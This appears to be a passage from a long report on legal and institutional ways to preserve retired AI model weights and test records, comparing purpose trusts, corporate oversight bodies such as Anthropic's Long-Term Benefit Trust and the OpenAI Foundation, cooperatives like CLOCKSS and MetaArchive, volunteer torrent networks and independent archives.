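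Most of these rules allow a fifty-year arrangement, but the Uniform Trust Code's standard 21-year limit on enforcing non-charitable purpose trusts does not. Such a trust created in 2027 could become unenforceable in 2048, with 29 years still to run. Some states have lengthened the period, so the depositor needs to check the state's statute.

A trust that can last forever may outlive its purpose. If a charitable purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or unlawful, a court can use a power called cy-près to redirect the property to a similar purpose. The Uniform Trust Code also allows this when a purpose has become wasteful, and English law allows it when a purpose no longer provides a suitable and effective use of the property.

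Suppose a trust keeps one model's weights secret so that only approved safety researchers can study them, and somebody leaks the weights. Secrecy would no longer serve any purpose, and a court could use cy-près to let the trust spend its money on preserving another model. Courts use a separate power, often called deviation, to change how trustees carry out a purpose that can still be achieved. If a deed required the trustee to run the model on its original chips, for example, the trustee would need deviation once nobody could repair them. Cy-près is not available for private trusts, and its use for non-charitable purpose trusts depends on local law, so the deeds for these trusts need to include instructions for what happens if the purpose fails.

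### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each (about $4,400). He wanted the cities to lend the money at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. After 100 years, the cities would spend most of each fund on public works and lend out the rest for another century. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to just over £4 million by the end, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

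In 1990 Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. The money had lasted 200 years, through a civil war and the Depression, but the lending scheme broke down as apprenticeships declined and suitable borrowers became scarce. Boston's managers placed much of their fund with an insurance company in the nineteenth century, and Philadelphia later lent mainly for house purchases. The two trustees had the same instructions and starting sum but ended with very different amounts, so anyone setting up a trust needs to examine the trustee even if the deed is well drafted.

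Franklin's gifts are good evidence that a trust can preserve property for two centuries, at least when the trustee is a city, which can outlive any person. But their use also drifted from its original purpose. That kind of neglect is a greater risk for files than for money, because a model may stop running if nobody tests it, whereas an ignored fund still earns interest.

### The Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation

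Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left her estate for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. The estate was mainly oil-company shares worth roughly $10 million. After Shell bought the company in 1979, the gift was worth about $250 million. In 1984 its trustee, the San Francisco Foundation, asked a court to apply cy-près so that the foundation could spend some of the money in poorer neighbouring counties, arguing that Buck would have wanted this if she had known how large the gift would become.

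In 1986 the court refused to replace the trust's purpose just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Marin still had charitable needs, so the purpose had not failed. The San Francisco Foundation resigned as trustee, and a new foundation in Marin took over. This precedent is encouraging for a depositor, since it means a trustee can't discard a clear purpose merely because it has found a better use for the money.

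The foundation Albert Barnes set up in 1922 fared worse. Its purpose was to teach art with his own collection, which he housed in a gallery outside Philadelphia. His deed required the pictures to stay exactly where they hung at his death and restricted the endowment to safe, low-yielding bonds. Barnes died in 1951, and by about 2000 the money had almost run out. Three large charities offered to help raise $150 million if the foundation moved the collection into the city and enlarged its board.

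A Pennsylvania judge approved the move in 2004, after finding no less drastic way to save the foundation, and the new gallery opened in 2012. He complained that the state attorney general's office, which supported the move, had done little at the hearings except back the foundation's lawyers, so nobody with full standing had tested the foundation's evidence. When opponents later asked him to reopen the case, he ruled that they had no standing. The collection survived and far more people now see it, but the court overrode one of the settlor's clearest instructions.

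These two outcomes differed in large part because the Buck Trust could afford to follow its deed and the Barnes Foundation could not. They are only two cases, both famous because they were unusual, but funding also matters under the legal tests. If a trust can't pay for its purpose, that purpose is impracticable and a court may change it. A developer that gives a trust strict terms but too little money has therefore made a weaker commitment than the deed suggests.

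### Danish industrial foundations

Denmark's industrial foundations provide a count of many organisations, which famous cases can't. An industrial foundation is a charitable or private foundation that owns a controlling share of a business. The best known are those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. An industrial foundation has no owners or members who could claim its capital, and the law requires it to preserve that capital. Some founders also forbade the foundation to sell the company except in a crisis.

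*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) uses official registers to compare companies owned by industrial foundations with other Danish firms. Foundation-owned companies had a 60% chance of surviving past the age of 40, compared with 10% for the other firms. Their median lifetime was 66 years, compared with 16.

Much of that gap could come from how foundations begin. A founder typically gives a company to a foundation after running it for a generation, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. To reduce this bias, Børsting and colleagues also compare only companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, about 35% of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80% of the others. At a constant hazard rate, the half-lives would be about 48 and 13 years.

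The smaller comparison is more persuasive, though some founders handed over their companies later than 30, so some of the bias would remain. The registers also leave out companies that closed before 2000, so both groups probably look more durable than they were. When the researchers matched foundation-owned companies with similar firms, foundations' shareholdings were no longer significantly more stable than those of other large owners. Nine industrial foundations helped fund the research under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence.

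The study measures how long the companies last but gives no survival rate for the foundations themselves. It suggests that an owner without shareholders of its own can protect an organisation for decades, but it does not show that such an owner would look after an unprofitable archive. A foundation funded by a brewery's dividends has a financial reason to keep the brewery going. In a sample of 119 foundation charters, 68% also made the company's interests one of the foundation's goals. Old model weights pay no dividends, so a foundation would keep them only if its charter required it to.

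Supervision is the part of the Danish model most worth copying. A public authority oversees the foundations, and important changes to their charters need its approval, so a board can't rewrite its foundation's purpose on its own.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI each have an outside body above them with a public mission. A depositor may hear either body cited as a reason to trust the company with old models, so it helps to check what each one holds.

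Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust owns a special share, Class T. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The share carries no vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

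Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three seats. The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees themselves after notifying the board's nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes one conflict of loyalty.

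The trust's known asset is its Class T share in Anthropic. It does not have custody of any model, so trust law protects the share but not the weights, which belong to the company. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could claim the models, and the trustees would have only the right to elect the company's directors.

The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy under the registration statement, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they do not decide what happens to old files from day to day. They do have a right to advance notice of some decisions. Under the charter in force before the share sale, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Depositing powerful weights with an outside custodian might therefore require notice to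 the trust, but it is unclear whether deleting them would.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The agreement that governs it was still unpublished in early October 2026, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported later that month that its terms had not been disclosed. Before the share sale, a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees, but Anthropic had not published the full details. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

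The founders' new share changes this balance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people who run the company can remove a check on it. That may be sensible protection against bad trustees, but it makes the trust a weak guarantee of any promise that the founders and employees no longer want to keep.

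As described in 2023, the trust agreement could be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, but not by researchers, users or the public. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Under Delaware law, stockholders in a listed company of this type can sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $88.91 closing price that Zinner gives for 20 November, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares.

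A university endowment or a group of campaigners could afford that. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. A board that deleted an old model to save money could probably defend the choice.

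### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit corporation, not a trust, but its directors owe fiduciary duties and its assets are charitable. Gioino (2026) explains in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and that its safety committee can veto decisions about safety. These formal powers are greater than those of Anthropic's trust, but nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people supervise the company and run it.

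The foundation's main legal advantage is that public officials can enforce its duties. California and Delaware regulate it as a charity, and it made an agreement with their attorneys general in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The attorneys general can go to court without buying shares or persuading other investors. Investors cannot dismiss the foundation's directors. But the agreement can change. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it to make a share sale easier.

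No published arrangement gives the foundation custody of OpenAI's weights or records. It could take custody, which would be better than relying on a promise by the company. If OpenAI irrevocably gave the foundation a copy of the GPT-4o weights for research, with money to look after it, the copy would become charitable property and two attorneys general could ask what had happened to it. Directors who sit on both boards would still have a conflict of interest whenever someone wanted to use the files as evidence against OpenAI, so a separate charity with different directors would be a better recipient.

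| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Delaware purpose trust | Non-profit corporation |
| What it controls | Election and removal of four of Anthropic's seven directors | Appointment of every director of the operating company, and a veto on safety decisions |
| Who can change the arrangement | Full terms not public in October 2026; founders and employees together can overrule it, on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI, within limits that two attorneys general supervise |
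| Who can sue | The company and certain large, long-term stockholders, on the 2023 description | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Custody of weights or records | None | None under any published arrangement |

### Why control over a board is a poor substitute for custody

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can get round guardians who do not hold the asset they protect. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board whose members chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the later conflict between them. In July 2021, at the board's insistence and over Unilever's objections, the company announced that it would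 not renew its Israeli licence because of sales in Israeli-controlled territories. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed. In 2022, Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling there permanently.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most of the directors departed. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They call such guardians "agents without principals", because nobody outside can replace them, and they think Anthropic's old arrangement for dismissing trustees made the risk more manageable. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

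Their analysis concerns guardians who can override a business, and a trust that only stores files has far less scope to damage investors. Letting the developer's investors dismiss the trustees would also be wrong for custody, since the investors might do so when the files became embarrassing. But the point about accountability applies fully, because trustees who choose their own successors and answer to nobody could neglect a collection for decades. The deed therefore needs outside enforcers.

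Both episodes also support giving the trustee physical possession of what it protects. Ben & Jerry's directors had legal rights over a brand that Unilever owned and operated, and OpenAI's directors had authority over models that only the staff could run. A trustee that keeps the weights, the inference code and the keys on its own premises is much harder to bypass, because the developer could refuse to help it but could not delete its copy.

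### Rule by the dead and rewritten purposes

Critics of perpetual trusts object that people long dead should not control property that the living need. John Stuart Mill argued in 1833 that the state should respect a donor's instructions for a limited time and then be free to change them, because nobody can foresee what a distant generation will need. Franklin's loans to apprentices support his argument, and perhaps so does the Buck Trust, which kept a fortune in a rich county. An AI developer writing a deed in 2027 knows even less about 2077. The deed might still restrict access to a model after it had become harmless, or require software that nobody could maintain.

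The opposite complaint is that trustees and courts change a trust's purposes too readily once the settlor is gone. The Barnes case is the standard example. A depositor has particular reason to worry, because the trust is meant to stop a later board from doing what it finds convenient. The original promise is not very credible if trustees can obtain a new purpose whenever money is short.

The first objection is weaker than usual when a trust holds a model, because storing a few terabytes ties up little wealth and leaves later generations free to ignore the files. Keeping them for a century without anyone using them would waste some money, but deleting them after twenty years would be irreversible. The objection is stronger against rules on access, which can keep useful material from living people for no good reason.

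The deed should therefore be strict about the few irreversible acts and flexible about the rest. Trustees need freedom to convert file formats, replace hardware, move between buildings and admit new kinds of researcher. Before they destroy the last copy of anything or publish secret weights, they should have to notify every named enforcer and obtain a court's approval. A review every ten years, with the enforcers present, would let the trustees relax access rules that no longer protect anyone. The deed should also name a fallback purpose in case the first one fails, so that a future judge does not have to guess what the developer would have wanted.

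## Running custody as a cooperative

A cooperative relies on its members to keep watch on it, whereas a charitable trust needs somebody outside it to watch the trustees. The members own the cooperative, pay for it and have a reason to complain if it loses something they need. This works only while they still need the service. Two membership archives set up for universities and libraries lost members and closed, one after six years and the other after about twenty.

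### How members own and run it

AI developers and universities might form a cooperative in which each member pays yearly dues, stores files in a shared archive and helps elect a board to run it. Traditionally each member has one vote, whatever its size. Co-operatives UK (2017) also describes cooperatives that give members votes in proportion to the business they do, and others in which each type of member elects its own directors.

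The voting rule matters most when members differ in size. Suppose four developers each pay $500,000 a year and 20 universities each pay $10,000. The developers supply 91% of the money, but if every member has one vote, the universities hold 20 of the 24 votes. The universities could open the developers' files without the developers' consent, so the developers would probably never join. If votes followed payments, the developers could make every decision without the universities. Giving each group half the board seats would prevent either from acting alone.

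A member that stops paying usually loses its vote. At the Center for Research Libraries (2025), only member libraries that are current on their dues can vote, and two-thirds of the board can expel a member that defaults. Members can also resign, which puts pressure on the board to serve them well, but each departure leaves fewer members to cover the same fixed costs.

A member that resigns would normally take its files with it, so a developer could join, get credit for openness, and withdraw its evaluation records when a lawsuit looked likely. To prevent this, the deposit agreement should let the cooperative keep a copy permanently.

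Any surplus goes into reserves. If the reserves are indivisible, members cannot take a share when they leave or when the cooperative closes. On closure, whatever remains goes to another organisation with a similar purpose.

The board answers to the members, who can vote directors out. A bereaved family or a researcher in 2060 has no vote, and generally could not sue over a neglected file unless a contract or statute gave them standing. If every member would prefer an awkward record to disappear, nobody inside the cooperative has a reason to object. Setting the cooperative up as a charity helps, because a public official can then supervise it.

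### Who the members would be

Members pay to keep what they expect to use, so the choice of members largely determines what survives. The table lists the likely interests of four groups.

| Members | What they would pay to keep | What they might neglect or resist keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Weights they may study or reuse, and tests showing that they took care | Records that could help someone sue them |
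| Universities | Weights with working inference code, and full prompts and settings | Licences and other legal parts of the provenance |
| Insurers | Evaluation records, incident reports, and proof of which version was in use on a given day | Weights, once it is too late for anyone to bring a claim |
| Affected groups | The exact version people used, and records of whose data went into it | Tests unrelated to their own complaints |

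Insurers have money and need evidence for their work, but their interests are mixed because an insurer may have to pay if an old test shows that a developer it covers was negligent.

Groups affected by AI models disagree about whether models should be kept. Campaigners for GPT-4o want it preserved, while the mother who sued OpenAI in June 2026 wants models deleted if they were built from vulnerable users' conversations. Most such groups also can't afford membership dues. MetaArchive, a library cooperative, let individuals join for free, but they could not vote or store anything. An AI cooperative should give affected groups voting seats without charging them.

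Universities and insurers would probably be the best core members, because together they want both working models and detailed records. Developers have to deposit files, but they do not need a board majority to do that.

### The Digital Preservation Network

American universities started the Digital Preservation Network (DPN) in 2012 to copy research collections across several existing repositories with different software, owners and locations. In *The Digital Preservation Network (DPN) at the DLF Forum*, Weinraub (2015) described a guarantee that depositors could recover their files for at least 20 years. DPN planned to open for deposits in January 2016, and in December 2018 it announced that it was closing.

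The Digital Preservation Network's membership fell from 62 to 31, which its board considered too few to continue, according to the closure statement reproduced in *Sunsetting of Digital Preservation Network (DPN) Announced* (Price, 2018). At $20,000 per member, that would have cut yearly dues from $1.24 million to $620,000. Only 27 members ever deposited anything, so at least 35 paid for a service they never used.

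The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, gives several reasons why members made little use of the Digital Preservation Network (DPN). Several dozen libraries signed up fairly easily, especially after one of DPN's leaders pitched the idea to university presidents, but some may have joined more out of courtesy than commitment. Many libraries kept their collections on scattered systems that could not easily send files to DPN. University technology staff often thought ordinary cloud storage was safe enough. The pricing also discouraged use, because dues covered a fixed amount of new storage each year and some members waited for the next year instead of paying for more.

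The Digital Preservation Network (DPN) spent about $7 million, with 47% going to overhead, 40% to development and only 2% to operations. *The Demise Of The Digital Preservation Network* (DSHR, 2019) argues that the founding institutions wanted other libraries' money to support their own underused repositories, while customers needed a cheaper and easier way to deposit files. David Rosenthal, who wrote the blog post, helped create LOCKSS, a preservation system that he says the founders saw as a competitor, so his account of their motives calls for some caution. His point about customers is better supported, because DPN's own final report found that many institutions had no good process for preparing files.

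Probably no member lost files when DPN closed. DPN was a broker, and the repositories behind it held the data and promised an orderly transition. But DPN stopped accepting deposits some months before it announced the closure and, on legal advice, did not explain why. A custody agreement should require the custodian to tell depositors as soon as it considers closing.

Developers might join an AI cooperative for the publicity and deposit nothing, so a long list of members is weak evidence that the archive is working. Withholding each member's vote until someone else has tested its complete deposit would expose such members early.

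### The MetaArchive Cooperative

MetaArchive began in 2004 as a network of libraries and other institutions that stored one another's collections. Members had equal votes and set the prices, and the network kept each collection at five sites. In 2022 an institution paid $4,000 a year on a three-year term, plus $500 per terabyte. At those rates, ten model snapshots of two terabytes each would have cost $14,000 a year, if the storage charge covered all five copies.

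In 2023 the members approved a budget for closing the cooperative and a rule that its reserve should not fall below that amount. MetaArchive (2024) reports that Educopia, the non-profit that hosted the cooperative, then decided to require each community it hosted to support one full-time employee from January 2025, instead of half of one. Two more members left, and the projected reserve for the end of 2024 fell $14,000 below the minimum, a gap equal to the yearly dues of three and a half members. A task force concluded that even a hoped-for grant of $250,000 over three years would probably not save the cooperative.

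A team interviewed each member about its needs and matched it with possible new homes for its files (MetaArchive, 2024). Two other networks that use LOCKSS software, ADPNet and SAFE PLN, took in some members. The cooperative closed on 31 March 2025 and, according to Educopia's *MetaArchive Cooperative*, either returned members' data or placed it in temporary storage. A team at Stanford supports the temporary service using some of the old servers, according to LOCKSS Program's *Dandelion Archive*. The service has five listed participants, including Purdue University and the University of Louisville, and is not meant to take in new material.

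Members of the closure team argued in a presentation for CNI (2025), a coalition concerned with digital information, that the closure resulted from the cooperative's stewardship policies rather than a failure of its strategy. That is generous, since the cooperative had been losing members and money. But the reserve rule did make it start closing while it could still pay for an orderly shutdown.

Every collection also had an owner that could take it back, but an AI cooperative might hold the weights of a developer that had gone bankrupt years earlier, with nobody to collect them. At least one member should agree in advance to take over such files, and the deposit agreement should give that member the legal right to keep them.

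Membership organizations that do related work face similar pressures. Sanders announced in *Organization Update* that the Software Preservation Network, which works to keep old software usable, is also closing. A custodian of old inference code might have turned to the network for help.

### CLOCKSS and its trigger events

Libraries and publishers jointly govern CLOCKSS, a dark archive of academic journals and books. It is legally a California charity, not a cooperative, and its directors hold the rights that members would otherwise have. It still works much like a cooperative, because each governing library and publisher pays a fee and appoints a director. Libraries and publishers have 12 board seats each, according to CLOCKSS's *Governance and Organization*. Twelve libraries around the world each keep a complete copy of the archive, which now contains 64 million articles.

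A trigger event opens the material, for example when a publisher closes, drops a title or suffers a permanent technical failure. Unless the owner of the rights consents to release, CLOCKSS's *Bylaws of the Digital Distributed Community Archive* (2024) set out this procedure:

1. The board determines in good faith that no publisher has made the material available for at least six months in a row, and that it knows of no successor to the rights.
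2. It tries to contact the publisher at least twice, no less than 30 days before any release, and considers the reply.
3. At least 75% of all directors vote for release, with no more than two against.
4. CLOCKSS copies the material to host organisations, which make it free to everyone.

CLOCKSS had opened 53 titles by late 2018 and has now opened 82, so its release procedure works. With 24 directors, 18 must vote in favour, and three can block a release. This reasonably protects a publisher's copyright, but if AI developers held 12 of the seats, any three of them could keep a damaging evaluation record closed for fear that their own would be opened next. A court or an independent panel should decide whether to open those records.

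The trigger would also need to change. A retired model could meet the six-month test soon after its shutdown, but publishing its weights freely might be unsafe. Unpublished evaluation records were never available, so waiting for them to become unavailable makes little sense. An AI cooperative could instead open weights to approved researchers after retirement and a safety review, and open evaluation records on a fixed date or when the developer closes.

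CLOCKSS adopted a formal succession plan in 2018. Stanford, Edinburgh, Alberta and Berlin's Humboldt University signed an agreement to keep preserving the archive if CLOCKSS ended. All four already hosted complete copies, so they would not have to move the files in a crisis. In an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), the archive's director said that a board committee had spent months considering how CLOCKSS might fail, and that the committee would oversee any handover.

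The plan's one weak point is that Stanford is a successor and its staff also run the archive under contract. If Stanford withdrew, CLOCKSS would lose its operator and one of its successors at the same time, and the other three universities would have to manage without the team that developed the software.

CLOCKSS has avoided DPN's main problem because publishers deposit routinely and pay partly according to how much they deposit. But it has to persuade libraries to pay for something they could get free, since anyone can read triggered material. CLOCKSS's *FAQs* offer libraries a voice in decisions and point out that they might otherwise have to pay for access to abandoned journals. This seems to be enough for now. CLOCKSS reports 300 supporting libraries, the same number as in 2018, while the number of publishers has risen from 260 to 829.

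### Swift and the value of daily use

Swift, the cooperative through which banks send one another payment instructions, was founded in 1973. Its members use it every working day, so they would notice a failure almost at once and could not easily do without it. An archive that members open once in ten years lacks these advantages. An AI cooperative could gain some of them by also offering a service that members use regularly, such as a shared testing laboratory or a register of model versions, and funding the archive from the same dues.

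Swift allocates shares and board seats according to how much each country's banks use its network, rather than giving each member one vote. Swift's *Share re-allocation* explains that the cooperative adjusts the shares at least every three years. The six countries with the largest shareholdings can each propose two directors, the next ten can propose one each, and the others can together propose up to three. In an archive, basing shares and board seats on use would favour whoever stored or retrieved the most, which could easily be the developers.

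Governments can make even an indispensable cooperative cut off its members. Swift is a Belgian company and must obey EU law, so in 2012 it cut off Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. In March 2022 it disconnected seven Russian and three Belarusian institutions. Finance.ua's *ЄС відключив 33 російські банки від SWIFT у межах нового пакета санкцій* reports that the EU cut off another 33 Russian banks in its 21st sanctions package. On 23 November 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting off about 60 more, according to nra.lv's *Brisele grib atslēgt 60 Krievijas bankas no SWIFT* (2026). Swift's other members had no say in the law, and DLA Piper (2022) noted that Swift had not published the minutes of the board meeting on the first Russian and Belarusian bans.

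Governments may also want the data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from Swift's American data centre, and the public learned of this only in 2006. Swift later stopped storing intra-European messages in the United States.

Sanctions law could force an international AI cooperative to exclude a university in a sanctioned country, even if the other members wanted to keep it. Crossref, a membership body for scholarly publishers, has a class of non-voting members partly because sanctions law may require it. The deposit agreement should let the cooperative suspend a member's access and vote while continuing to store its files, as far as the law allows.

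### Demutualisation

Members of a cooperative can sometimes vote to turn it into an ordinary company and divide its value among themselves, which is called demutualisation. The current members receive wealth that earlier generations built up, and later generations lose the cooperative.

The best-known cases are British building societies, lenders that belonged to their savers and borrowers. A 1986 law let them become companies if their members agreed. The Halifax, founded in 1853, converted in 1997 and gave shares to more than seven million people. Some savers opened accounts at other societies just to collect the next payout. By the end of 2008, none of the societies that had converted was still independent.

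As a cooperative loses members, those who remain have more to gain from closing it and dividing its reserves, and fewer people are left to defend the archive. If an archive has 20 members and $10 million in reserves, each could gain $500,000 by closing it. If 15 members leave without taking a share, each of the remaining five could gain $2 million.

Indivisible reserves remove this reward. At CLOCKSS, 75% of the directors can vote to dissolve the organisation, but its bylaws dedicate its property irrevocably to charitable, literary or educational purposes. Anything left after it pays its debts must go to other tax-exempt non-profits. In Britain, a community benefit society, a relative of the cooperative, can adopt a legal lock on its assets that later members cannot vote away.

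An AI archive's asset lock should cover its files as well as its cash. Otherwise members could sell access to old weights and share the proceeds.

### Antitrust risk when developers act together

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

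Plaintiffs who accuse competitors of colluding have to prove that an agreement existed, which is hard to do from public statements alone. A custody cooperative would have signed rules, minutes and recorded votes, so the dispute would be about whether its rules harmed competition. Sharing storage probably would not harm competition, but agreeing on when to retire models might, because customers would lose products at a time the competitors had chosen together. A joint rule keeping all retired weights closed for ten years would also carry some risk, since old models that anyone could download might compete with the new ones that developers sell.

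Another danger is that members will exclude a rival. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative, over bylaws that let its member newspapers obstruct the admission of their competitors. An AI cooperative should therefore accept deposits from any developer that meets published technical and financial conditions. CLOCKSS is a useful model because a publisher needs the approval of two-thirds of the directors to join the board, but can take part without a seat by paying the fee and meeting the board's other requirements.

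The members can reduce the remaining antitrust risk by keeping business decisions out of the cooperative. Each developer should decide alone when to retire a model, and only the archive's staff should see unreleased files. Crossref's *Board & governance* shows that an organisation of competing publishers can operate under a standing antitrust policy. American founders can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, though private plaintiffs can still sue. The simplest protection is for universities and insurers to run the cooperative and for developers only to deposit files.

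### Volunteer networks for open weights

Once developers have published a model's weights, volunteers can preserve them without a company, dues or a board. Alvy describes LibreAGI, a private file-sharing network that people have to ask to join. It uses BitTorrent, which lets users download files directly from one another. Members earn credits for sharing files, and they earn four times the basic rate for a model with only one copy left. LibreAGI checks files against the original sources and maintains a cryptographically signed public catalogue, so that others could rebuild the network if it disappeared. LLM Torrents and DrForbin are similar projects.

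Spreading storage among many people protects it from the failure of a single operator. Myrient, a volunteer archive of at least 390 terabytes of video games, announced that it would shut down at the end of March 2026. Its operator was paying more than $6,000 a month that donations did not cover, according to Particle.news' *Myrient, Major Community Game Archive, to Shut Down March 31*. LibreAGI's members each pay for their own disks, so no one person has a bill of that size. But no contract requires members to keep any file, so a volunteer could delete the last copy.

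The case for volunteers is strongest for large, well-known models. The programmer antirez argues that attempts to preserve the whole internet will fail because they cost a lot and earn nothing. He recommends the much simpler task of preserving public weights, partly because large models contain an imperfect, compressed version of the web. A few capable models would be enough to preserve that version.

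Safety researchers often need material that volunteers can rarely supply, because developers rarely publish it. They may want checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training, to study how a dangerous behaviour developed. They also need the prompts and settings of an old test to repeat it. SeaWolf-AI, a developer that released a small model with its data recipe, training logs and checkpoints, says that most "open" models come with only the weights.

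A cooperative cannot obtain closed models such as GPT-4o unless someone leaks them. ITPro's *Calls for AI models to be stored on Bitcoin gain traction* reports that after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked, a developer urged others to spread LLaMA and a model derived from it through BitTorrent and the Bitcoin blockchain. Once copies circulate this way, nobody can recall them, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

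LibreAGI's credit system also rewards rarity, which is only loosely related to research value. An obscure variant made by one person at home could earn more per gigabyte than an early version of a widely used model whose flaws affected millions of people. A university could correct for this cheaply by joining such a network, storing the versions its researchers need, and publishing the test prompts and settings alongside them. It should still keep its own copy of each file, because it cannot require other members to keep one.

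## Depositing with an independent archive

An independent archive commits in writing to keeping the files it accepts, while a file-sharing volunteer can stop at any time. Preservation is its main work, so it will keep files it has no use for, which the members of a cooperative may not. It suits evaluation records and provenance documents well, but probably not secret weights. Most public weights are on the website of Hugging Face, a company rather than an archive, where the person who uploaded a model can delete it.

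### What happens to a deposit

If a developer offers a university archive all its records from ten years of model testing, an archivist first decides what to keep, a step called appraisal. Archives routinely turn down most of what they could have. The US National Archives permanently keeps only 1% to 3% of the records federal agencies create. For a model, the archive might keep every safety test and a small sample of the automatic checks engineers ran each night. The archivist should make that choice, since the developer has an interest in leaving out the tests that went badly.

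Archival theory gives a reason to prefer raw test logs to a polished report. Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted Data Forever*, define a record as a document that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps for action or reference. They argue that because a record is a by-product of work, it is impartial about the questions later researchers will ask. This argument is weaker for a company that expects lawsuits, because its employees will watch what they write. Even so, a log that engineers needed for their jobs is harder to slant than a summary written for publication.

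The two sides then sign a deposit agreement. CCSDS, the committee of space agencies behind the main archival standard, distinguishes custody of a file from ownership of the intellectual property in it (CCSDS 2020), so the agreement must state which rights the archive receives. The archive needs at least the right to copy the files and convert them to new formats. CCSDS advises settling the rights holder's conditions at the start, so that the archive can act on them without asking permission each time. This is close to essential for AI models, because the developer may no longer exist when the files need converting.

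The next step is to describe each file in a catalogue entry, so that a stranger can tell what it is. A folder of test outputs is of little use unless its entry records the model snapshot that produced them, the snapshot's numerical precision, the date and the person who ran the test.

Access rules can be strict. English councils must keep adoption records for at least 100 years and may disclose them only under restrictions, as Gloucestershire County Council's *retaining digital information over the long term* explains. But an archive can't promise to keep records from a court. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that the tapes would stay sealed until their deaths. Police investigating a 1972 murder obtained some of the tapes through American subpoenas in 2013. With such cases in mind, few developers' lawyers will advise depositing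 damaging test results voluntarily.

### Making the files usable by strangers

Most professional archives follow the Open Archival Information System (OAIS) model, which CCSDS wrote for space data and other fields adopted. The current edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). In its draft of that edition, CCSDS lists six duties. The archive must:

- negotiate for suitable material and accept it;
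- obtain enough control over the material to preserve it;
- decide which users it serves, known as the designated community;
- make sure those users can understand the material without help from its makers;
- follow written procedures that protect the material even if the archive itself closes, with no deletions outside an approved policy;
- give users access to the material, with evidence that it is authentic.

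The fourth duty separates an archive from a storage company, which only has to return the same bytes. An archive that held GPT-4o would also have to ensure that engineers who had never worked at OpenAI could run it. A fair test would be to ask two such engineers to use the files to reproduce a hundred saved outputs. ISO added the idea of "Preservation Objectives" to the 2025 edition so that archives could test understandability more consistently.

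Users' background knowledge will change. A machine-learning engineer in 2026 needs no explanation of a tokenizer, but one in 2056 might, so the archive has to notice such changes and add explanations while someone can still write them. *Managing Research Data in Big Science* (Gray, Carozzi and Woan, 2011) identifies a similar problem in large physics projects, whose custom software may depend on specialised knowledge that nobody has written down.

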